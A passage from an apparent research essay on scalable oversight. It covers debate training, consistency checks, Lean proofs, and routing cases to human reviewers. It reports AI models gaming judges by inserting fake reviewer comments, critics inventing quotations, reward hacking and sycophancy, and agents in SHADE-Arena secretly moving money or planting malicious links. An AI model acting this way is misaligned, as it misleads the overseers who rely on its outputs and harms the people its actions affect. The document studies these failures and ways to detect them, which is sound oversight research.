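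Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or another reviewer. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off near its peak.

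| What the model trained on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge's verdicts, with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The percentage is less certain than it looks, because only one training run used the true answers. If that run's peak had been one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it had been one point lower, 57%. The stability after the peak matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key could not see when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

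Two other attempts to make the judge's job easier failed. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more sharply. The second failure is a little surprising, because the theory of debate relies on breaking work into steps that are easy to check. The DeepMind team speculates that the formatting rules distracted the solver from the mathematics.

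With the normal judge, rebuttals added nothing, as in the results from Elasky and colleagues. A rebuttal helped when the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The solver then became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. In the DeepMind team's preliminary trials, critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than no critic, but Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimized critic was enough. The amount of solver training may explain the difference, since a solver with enough practice could learn to get past any fixed critic, but neither experiment tested this directly.

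### Critics that hack the judge

The critic can also exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early DeepMind trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. According to the team's account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver's accuracy collapsed. A solver that loses whatever it writes gets little guidance about which solutions are right.

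The team therefore penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated. But a critic may be unable to explain a subtle error in 150 words, so a limit strict enough to stop bluster could also keep such errors hidden.

Even with the limits, the critic was not an honest reviewer. One version of its instructions was to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations. The DeepMind team compares the critic to a defense attorney who argues the case regardless of the facts, and accepts that the critic may lie. After training,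 the team keeps only the solver's first answer, so the critic's honesty matters only through its effect on the solver.

The DeepMind team discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which had a less reassuring result. As training went on, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. The solver can keep improving while the judge gets worse, as long as right solutions lose a little less often than wrong ones. One difference is that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve and judge from the start, and limited how long it could reason.

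Whether that outcome is a success depends on which models the developer wants to use. A better solver is useful even if its critic raises false objections. But a developer who wanted the critic and judge to review new code would get many false objections and a judge that accepted them.

The DeepMind team also trained critics using the true answers. The critics learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but they were slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict. So a critic may fail to recognize that an answer is wrong, fail to explain why, or fail to convince the judge.

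### From model judges to human ones

All these training experiments used models as judges, so their results apply most directly to companies that do the same. The DeepMind team expects current models to supply the rewards for training their successors, because people cannot read attempts that run to millions of tokens (word fragments). People would then write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol, but give few or no verdicts on individual answers.

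The experiments are better at revealing how human judges might fail than at predicting how often they will. People can also trust a fluent summary, prefer a longer argument or repeat an objection without testing it. But they may notice that a critic always objects forcefully and start to ignore it, whereas the frozen judge could not learn from one case to the next. A model judge also resembles the model it judges more closely than a person does. A gain measured with one kind of judge may be larger or smaller with the other. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people on questions where it did little for weaker model judges.

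The experiments with people provide little evidence about critics trained to win. Saunders, McAleese and their colleagues trained critics to be helpful, on summaries and short pieces of code. Nobody in those experiments faced a critic that had spent thousands of rounds learning which objections people fail to check.

Checking may also involve another model. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist noted that the AI had reported a fault in raw code that a human reviewer would not have opened, and that the fault, if real, would make the paper's core data wrong. Another thought a criticism seemed correct but could not be certain, because they had not read all the code. In some comments, the scientist reports checking the AI's claim with Claude Code, a coding agent. This may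 be sensible, but the verdict then depends on a second model as well as on the person who signs it.

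## Which errors can be found by contradiction or by formal proof?

Someone has to judge whether the arguments that critics and debaters produce are sound, but some errors can be found without that judgment. Once a person has stated a rule that correct answers must obey, a program can test millions of answers against it and report every violation.

### Three forecasts that cannot all be right

Suppose a model forecasts a 60% chance that the shop's bank will change its payment rules this year. It gives a 50% chance that the shop's system will fail if the bank does so, and a 45% chance that both will happen. The laws of probability require that

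P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

and 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.30, not 0.45. At least one of the three forecasts must be wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't show which. Lowering the last to 30% would fix the contradiction, and so would raising the first to 90% or the second to 75%.

A trader could make money from this mistake without knowing anything about banks. For 45 cents, the trader sells the model a bet that pays $1 if both events happen. The trader then stakes 30 cents on the rule change at the model's own odds, which returns 50 cents if it happens. Those 50 cents then go on the failure, which returns $1 if it happens too. If both events happen, that dollar pays off the first bet. Otherwise the trader owes nothing. In every case, the trader keeps 15 of the original 45 cents.

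Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Prices move as the trader buys, so small inconsistencies yield very little profit. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite score about a hundred times worse than forecasts of 50% and 51%.

### Testing answers that nobody can grade

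*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such rules for models whose individual answers people can't mark as right or wrong. Its clearest case was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. No one can say exactly how good Leela's estimate of a position is, but any beginner knows that rotating a board without pawns or castling can't change who is winning.

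They tried rotations and reflections on 200,000 positions of this kind. Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The estimated chance of winning changed by as much as 69 percentage points. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The search method matters when failures are this rare. An algorithm that repeatedly modified positions to make the contradictions worse found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

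The language models of the time did much worse at forecasting. This table gives the share of tests in which each model contradicted itself badly:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
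| The chance of two events is the same whichever one you start from | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved a lot on the simple rules and little on the last one, so harder rules may stay useful for longer as models improve.

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, then altered their criminal records and compared the decisions. In 78 cases, the model denied bail but granted it when the suspect's record was worse. Lawyers would hardly defend that pattern, even though they might disagree about who deserved bail.

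In these tests, people chose the rules and checked by hand that the reworded questions still meant the same thing, and the program did the rest. The check was needed because a careless paraphrase would have produced a false alarm.

### Consistent and wrong

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models and found that those with fewer contradictions also made better forecasts. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including the one in the bank example, but weak for others. Consistency checks can therefore help compare models on questions about 2028, whose answers nobody can look up yet, but they don't show whether any particular forecast is right. A model that answered 90%, 50% and 45% about the bank would pass the check even if the bank had no plans to change anything.

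The same limit affects tools for spotting hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested common detectors on 16 models. The detectors were good at identifying which answers stayed the same when the prompt changed, but poor at identifying which were right. Asking again will therefore expose a model that is guessing, but not one that has learned something false. The strongest model in *Humanity's First Exam*, for instance, failed the same questions on nearly every try.

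*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models' judgments of their own work agreed with what they had produced. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, then choose a different option when asked to solve it. In a medical test, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for benchmark scores. Ten models are not many, and some other difference between them could explain the link. But I would expect a model that has the same mistaken idea while writing and reviewing to approve its own work, so consistency alone might be a poor basis for choosing a reviewer.

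### Catching a lie

Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency tests would also reveal lies, because they assumed that staying consistent is easier when telling the truth. *Telling FIBS* (2026) shows how a contradiction can reveal a lie. The researchers asked a model a question ten times in a neutral setting and kept the question only if all ten answers agreed. They then added a hint that pushed the model toward a different answer, and asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. If the model had changed its answer and said yes, it contradicted its ten earlier answers.

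Someone who read only the conversation with the hint could not have spotted this. An overseer can use the same method by asking important questions again in a fresh conversation, leaving out whatever might have given the model a reason to lie. This works only if the overseer correctly guesses that reason and the model doesn't tell the same lie both times.

*Telling FIBS* used these contradictions as an answer key for testing probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested a probe of this kind by asking models whether they had lied in their last message and reading their internal activity as they answered. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) was 0.82, while guessing would score 0.5. The researchers had set the probe to flag 1% of ordinary answers. If it also flagged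 1% of the honest answers in the test, it must have caught about 65% of the lies.

That is useful, but a shop would still miss a third of the lies, and the method needs access to the model's internals. It may also do worse on a model that is playing a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed. A contradiction check could fail too, because a conspiracy theory can be internally consistent.

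### Training a model to agree with itself

Contradictions can reveal errors, but training models not to contradict themselves can make their answers worse. In the bank example, the simplest repair is to change 45% to 30%, which makes the forecast worse if 45% was the only correct number.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to follow chosen consistency rules. It broke those rules less often, but it did no better on rules left out of the adjustment, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but contradictions between answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

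Training can do more damage than prompting. *CLARity* (2025) reports a trial in which a simple pattern-matching program rewarded a model for consistent reasoning. Answer accuracy fell by 11.4%, and the model learned to write short responses in whatever format the patterns matched. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes a more careful method, which rewards a judge model when its verdict on a whole set of rules fits the verdicts that the untrained model gave on each rule separately. A penalty also discourages the model from changing those separate verdicts, since the reward would otherwise rely on verdicts the model no longer gives.

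Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that had already learned to misbehave in known ways. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task, but it increased sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A developer who trains for consistency should at least keep some consistency rules out of training, so that those rules can still provide a fair test of the model.

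### Checking every step

Formal proof is much stronger than a consistency check because it can show that a claim is true, not only that some answer is false. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software nearly always does the checking, and Lean is mathematicians' favorite program for it.

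In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe a small trusted core that checks proofs from untrusted sources. The check is the same whether a careful mathematician or a deceptive model wrote the proof. Lean checks every step, whereas the judge in cross-examination relies on a challenger to find the bad one.

Until recently, formal proof took too much work to be practical. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human labor. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model verify their own papers.

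These checks can also find faults in human work. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe 43.1 million lines of code for a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. They found a problem in one published argument and had to prove that part another way.

A formal proof can even settle a question for people who can't follow the argument. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations mostly incomprehensible, but they have little doubt that the result is correct because it came with a formal proof in Lean. They are less happy about the effect on mathematics, since people learn nothing from a proof they can't understand.

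### The three withdrawn papers

In OpenAI's next release, an error got through where there was no such check. The company published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had ruined an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from Xena, a project that helps mathematicians learn Lean.

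This is only weak evidence that Lean helps. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, so a single error had roughly a 55% chance of being in one of the others even if Lean made no difference. The better reason to trust the check is that Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on the wrong sign.

Retraction Watch adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, and that the mathematician Alex Townsend expects people to find more errors. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company promises to add more formal proofs as it obtains them.

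### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

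That slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. The dangerous slips make a statement easier to prove. If a typing error required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof because the statement covered no cases. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, spotted a small slip in an example that OpenAI had published, where a condition meant for one function named another. An OpenAI researcher confirmed the error.

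An expert can usually compare a short statement with the paper in a few minutes, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. The statement of the Hodge conjecture in one collection rests on more than 10,000 lines that aren't in Lean's trusted library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because most mistakes in them would have made the theorem false. This evidence is weaker against mistakes that would have made the theorem easier to prove.

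Still, people have only 5,600 of the 43.1 million lines to read, or about one in 7,700. People read those lines because only they can say what they meant.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one in the paper. Of 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, Xena found about 38 where the paper's main result is missing from the code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the conjecture itself had been checked, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" might well assume it had. Avigad and colleagues say that many of the written and formal versions differ in subtle or significant ways.

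Somebody also has to run the check. Xena's first attempt to check Anthropic's 13 million lines ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. Lean's core has had at least one bug that could have made it accept an invalid proof. Lean can export its proofs, so an independent program can check them again, which is a sensible precaution for anything important.

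### From theorems to payment systems

Programs are mathematical objects, so Lean can be used to prove things about them too. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that an AI with no special training in proofs translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input, which testing could not do. In April 2026 de Moura described a more ambitious project to verify both the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app and the code that implements it. By contrast, the zlib proof covers only the Lean translation, not the original C code that most people run.

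Compression is also unusually easy to specify, since unpacking a packed file must give back the original. The shop's engineer would find refunds harder to specify. A rule that no order receives more than one refund would forbid a second partial refund to a customer who returned two items in different weeks. A better rule is that refunds never exceed what the customer paid. But a system that never refunded anyone would satisfy that rule, so the engineer must also require the system to pay every refund it approves.

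Even then, the proof depends on what the engineer assumes about the world outside the code. If the engineer assumes that the bank never deletes a request's identification number, but the bank deletes the numbers too soon, Lean could accept a valid proof that double refunds are impossible and customers would still get them. Proof checkers don't test such assumptions, but an engineer who remembers the old outage could question this one and prevent the double refunds.

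Other requirements have no formal version. Nobody knows how to write "the refund page doesn't mislead customers" or "the agent didn't hide a mistake from its reviewers" in Lean. The shop can prove that its refund totals add up and use the reviewing time this saves to check requirements like these.

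## Which cases should go to a person, and what should that person see?

Even after a shop has proved what it can about its refund code, more cases will need judgment than its engineers have time to read. Routing lets a model decide most of these cases and sends the rest to people. This works better than using the model alone only if people do better than the model on the cases they receive, so a good selection rule can matter more than people's average accuracy.

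### Sending people the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues tested a simple rule of giving people the cases the model is unsure about. The task was to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot. The team trained a 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to split each sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations and give a verdict. Trained raters had already judged every sentence, and the team treated the majority view among three of them as the correct answer.

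The team ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and kept the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict, so 18 out of 30 valid runs would mean 60% confidence.

The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right about 80.6%, taking the majority view of the five or six who rated each one. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people scored 71.3% and the model 60.5%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences adds

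(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

and brings the total to 89.3%. The doubtful sentences were harder for everyone, but the model's accuracy fell by 27 points on them and people's by only 9. The gain amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts, for roughly 1,500 human ratings.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which may have inflated it slightly. Other thresholds below 74% also beat the model alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

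In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose the rule for sending cases to a person on one set of cases and test it on another. They gave 16 AI agents 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence in it. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of audits and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital that chose GPT-5.4 for its higher score would therefore need 96 more reviews per thousand audits.

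### What the reviewer sees

The model's work on a doubtful case could help the person who receives it. It could also mislead, since the model got about 40% of these cases wrong. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 70 people, each of which saw a different part of the model's work or none of it. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups:

| What reviewers saw | Model right | Model wrong | All |
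|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the model's accuracy.)

Reviewers who saw everything in the last row did best when the model was right but much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. This over-reliance nearly cancelled the benefit. Reviewers who saw only the evidence had to draw their own conclusion. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so they could still be useful when the model had misread them.

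The model's selection of quotations seems to have been what helped. People who saw raw search results scored 68.7%, hardly better than those who saw nothing, and spent longer on each sentence than any other group.

Several obvious remedies for over-reliance failed. Every version of the assistant carried a warning that it could be misleading. Some groups also saw the model's confidence, which was always low on these sentences, but they still followed its wrong verdicts too often. In another trial, the team offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% right, but people who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts still relied on it too much.

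One group read two arguments from the model, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This one-turn debate prevented over-reliance but produced the lowest score of the ten, 64.9%, though the difference from unaided people could be due to chance. Reviewers may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as in any other version. The model also had not been trained to argue both sides.

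The team then repeated the evidence-only version with more people, so that each sentence had enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised the combined result to 91.3%.

### When reviewers get better

The evidence probably doesn't account for all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from unaided raters in the first round. People from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the raters who saw the evidence had already practiced the task.

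A later round supports this suspicion. Unaided individuals scored 82.7% over all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The combined result was 90.3% with routing to unaided people and 90.5% with routing to people who saw the evidence. On the doubtful sentences, reviewers who saw the model's full output, including its confidence, now did significantly worse than unaided reviewers, at 70.0% compared with 74.1%.

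Evidence helped beginners but made little difference to experienced raters. Engineers who review their own company's code every week are more like the experienced raters, so a company that tests a review tool on new staff could easily overestimate its value. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments should build in and test ways for people to learn, because people need to learn in order to adapt how they work with a model.

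### A gain of four questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried routing on a much wider range of work. They collected 1,886 items covering expert knowledge, fact-finding, long stories and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI answers came from GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, and the human answers came from 420 people recruited online. They dropped one set of questions that was too easy for the model, used 40% of the rest to set the routing rules and tested those rules on the remaining 952 items.

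People scored 49.9% by majority vote and the model scored 68.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the model alone. The team estimated that the experiment had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could be zero.

The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect router could raise accuracy by at most 8.9 points. The actual rule achieved less than a twentieth of that gain.

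The ceiling is low because people were right on fewer than three in ten of the items the model got wrong, which were about 31% of the total. Sending people the wrong cases also lowers accuracy. With these figures, sending people a randomly chosen item is roughly three times as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as to do the reverse.

### Why confidence missed the errors

Routing cases to a person by the model's confidence works only if that confidence is lower when the model is wrong. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

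On a mixed set of 191 items, the best measure of GPT-5-mini's confidence scored 0.81. On 306 deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues tried 39 measures, and all scored about 0.5. Adjusting the reported confidence afterward can't fix this. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Changing each 90% to 60% makes the figure accurate on average but doesn't show which answers are wrong.

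The worst results came from SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an agent does a legitimate task and may secretly do a harmful one as well. GPT-5-mini classified about 59% of them correctly, with high confidence throughout. An overseer who sent people only the transcripts it classified with low confidence would have missed many of the errors that mattered most.

Routing cases by type may work better. In another set of transcripts, AI tutors had a hidden goal. The cases that only people got right involved social manipulation, such as steering the conversation toward a researcher's email address, while those that only the model got right involved technical threats, such as a suspicious link. In SHADE-Arena, people recognized familiar kinds of fraud, while the model detected wrong amounts buried in routine operations. By analogy, the shop could have people read the coding agent's messages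 to staff and a model compare the refund amounts.

The team found these patterns by reading the disagreements afterward, and some of the groups were small. Nobody has yet shown that a rule based on them would work on new transcripts.

### Two suggestions or a list of subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the items where the model was least confident, and they kept 122 of those items for the final test.

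In one version, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model's own answer was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance.

People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it is milder than what Jain and colleagues found, because people did no worse with the suggestions than they did alone. The suggestions mostly made people agree with the model where it was already right, which adds nothing to a combined system, and the best overall score stayed at 69.3%. People also favored the first suggestion even when the second was correct, so shuffling the order might help.

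In the other version, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average. It answered those on which its confidence was at least 80%, passed the rest to a person and combined the results. This helped with questions made up of separate lookups, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events. On 20 fact-finding questions, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On questions about long stories, it rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model passed almost none of those subtasks to people and had scored 62.5% on the same questions by itself.

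On the deception transcripts, the method got none of 17 right. Unaided people got 9 right by majority vote, and the model alone got 14. Each transcript came with a yes-or-no question about whether the AI's behavior was suspicious, so random guessing should have got about half right. In one transcript, a tutor chatting about gardening tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this case into ten subtasks on topics like weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The model produced 14 subtasks on topics like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all itself.

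None of those subtasks was to check whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so more careful reviewers would not have helped. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the AI's conduct, or showing people the whole transcript with the suspicious passages highlighted. An overseer could also add the main question to the list of subtasks before the model divides up the rest.

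### How typical these results are

In a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the results, the combination usually beat both when people were stronger than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy on decisions and to gain on creating content.

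Oversight with a strong model is unpromising because it consists mostly of decisions, and the model is often the better judge. Routing some cases to people is a way around this. Jain and colleagues found a group of cases where people were stronger, even though the model was stronger overall, and combining people and the model then beat either alone. Xu and colleagues looked for such a group with a newer model and harder questions, but couldn't find one using confidence.

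The 2026 follow-up by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that the problem is not fading. It found a shortfall of 0.20 standard deviations even after excluding eight outliers among its 54 experiments. Fading had seemed possible because, according to Recchia and colleagues, the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

The follow-up also found that people improved more when the AI gave explanations. This need not conflict with the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues observed. An explanation can lead a person to agree with a stronger model, which raises the person's score without improving on what the model would have achieved alone. Crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. The Jain and Xu studies both recruited people online, so trained experts might do better, but these comparisons are exploratory.

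### Calling in a second person

Disagreement between a person and a machine is another way to decide which cases need more human time. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) have a person and a machine judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. The first person commits to an answer before seeing the machine's, which avoids the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found.

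The final answer differs from the machine's only when both people disagree with the machine. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions people are right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Two people will rightly overrule the machine in

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 9.8%

of cases and wrongly overrule it in

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2%

so the system scores 82.6%. A majority vote of three people would score 78.4%. The tree also needs only 1.38 people per case on average, while the vote needs 2.42 if the third person votes only to break a tie.

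If the machine is right 90% of the time, the same two people would rightly overrule it in 4.9% of cases and wrongly in 8.1%. The system would then be right in 86.8% of cases, which is worse than the machine alone. With people who are right 70% of the time, overruling lowers accuracy once the machine is right more than about 84% of the time.

Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to decisions people had already made in six datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and whether offenders would be arrested again. In all six, the tree beat a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. However, it did worse than the machine alone in every dataset, partly because people's errors were correlated. In five of the datasets, people's answers were more similar to each other's than to the machine's, so when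 two people overruled the machine, they were often making the same mistake.

The tree is therefore better suited to places where the law or company policy requires a person to approve every decision. It meets that requirement with less human work than a panel, but it takes much more than routing. On the sentences that Jain and colleagues used, the tree would require at least 1,918 human decisions, while sending each doubtful sentence to one reviewer would require 280.

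An organization can also choose which kind of error to avoid by changing how readily the machine flags a case. At one extreme, the machine flags every change to the shop's code, and a change goes through only if both engineers clear it. At the other, the machine flags nothing, and both engineers must object to stop a change. For a payment system, where a missed fault may do more harm than a false alarm, the shop would want a setting closer to flagging everything.

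### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single person can judge a whole case. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial answers.

Suppose a model traces each of the shop's past failures to one of four components, and each component has its own engineer. For every failure, the shop picks one of the four engineers at random and asks whether their component caused it. Suppose the engineer said no for 1,000 failures, and in 100 of those the model had blamed the component the engineer ruled out. The model was wrong in those 100 cases. Each time, the engineer rules out one of the three wrong components at random, so this check catches about a third of the model's errors.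 The model was therefore wrong in about 300 of the 1,000 cases, which makes it about 70% accurate.

In general, with K possible answers, where q is the share of cases in which the model avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out,

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

which here is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Ruling out one answer gives less information than naming the right one, so the shop needs more of these replies. To match the precision of one full answer, it needs

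1 + (K − 2) ÷ accuracy

of them. With four components and a model that is 70% accurate, that is about 3.9. With 16 possible answers and a model that is 20% accurate, it is 71, which few companies would pay for.

No specialists took part in the experiments, so Yin and colleagues generated the replies from answers they already had. On medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, the method put a model's accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% they got from full answers. This confirms that the arithmetic works, but real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If engineers wrongly cleared their own component in 1% of cases, and the model had rightly blamed it each time, the estimate for four components would be three percentage points too low. Engineers may also be reluctant to admit that a failure was theirs.

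The formula also depends on choosing the engineer at random. It gives the wrong answer if a manager asks whoever seems most likely to be responsible, as a manager naturally would. Even when everything goes well, the shop learns that the model was wrong about 300 times but can identify only 100 of those errors. To find the other 200, it would have to ask more engineers about the same failures.

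## Who should decide what an audit looks for?

A routing rule divides up cases that somebody has already collected, each with a question to answer, but an audit of a whole model starts without cases or questions. Suppose the shop adds a chatbot that recommends products. Customers could ask it anything, and it could go wrong in ways that nobody at the shop has imagined. Even if the chatbot isn't concealing anything, the auditors have to suspect a particular problem before they can test for it.

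### From a surprise to a hypothesis

In 2005, Pirolli and Card described how analysts make sense of large amounts of data by alternating between looking for information and fitting it into a picture of what is going on. *What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues) adapted this idea to people who study an AI model. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) lists the resulting stages as surprise, schemas (groups of similar cases), hypotheses and assessment.

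One of their experts went through most of this cycle while testing a program that labels text as positive or negative. The expert was surprised when the program labeled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it misreads any sentence that begins with good news and ends with bad. Another expert made a similar guess after testing a sentence about employees who try hard but are always late. Anyone could now write dozens of such sentences, group them by type and see how often the program fails. Assessment then means deciding what the failures imply about the program as a whole.

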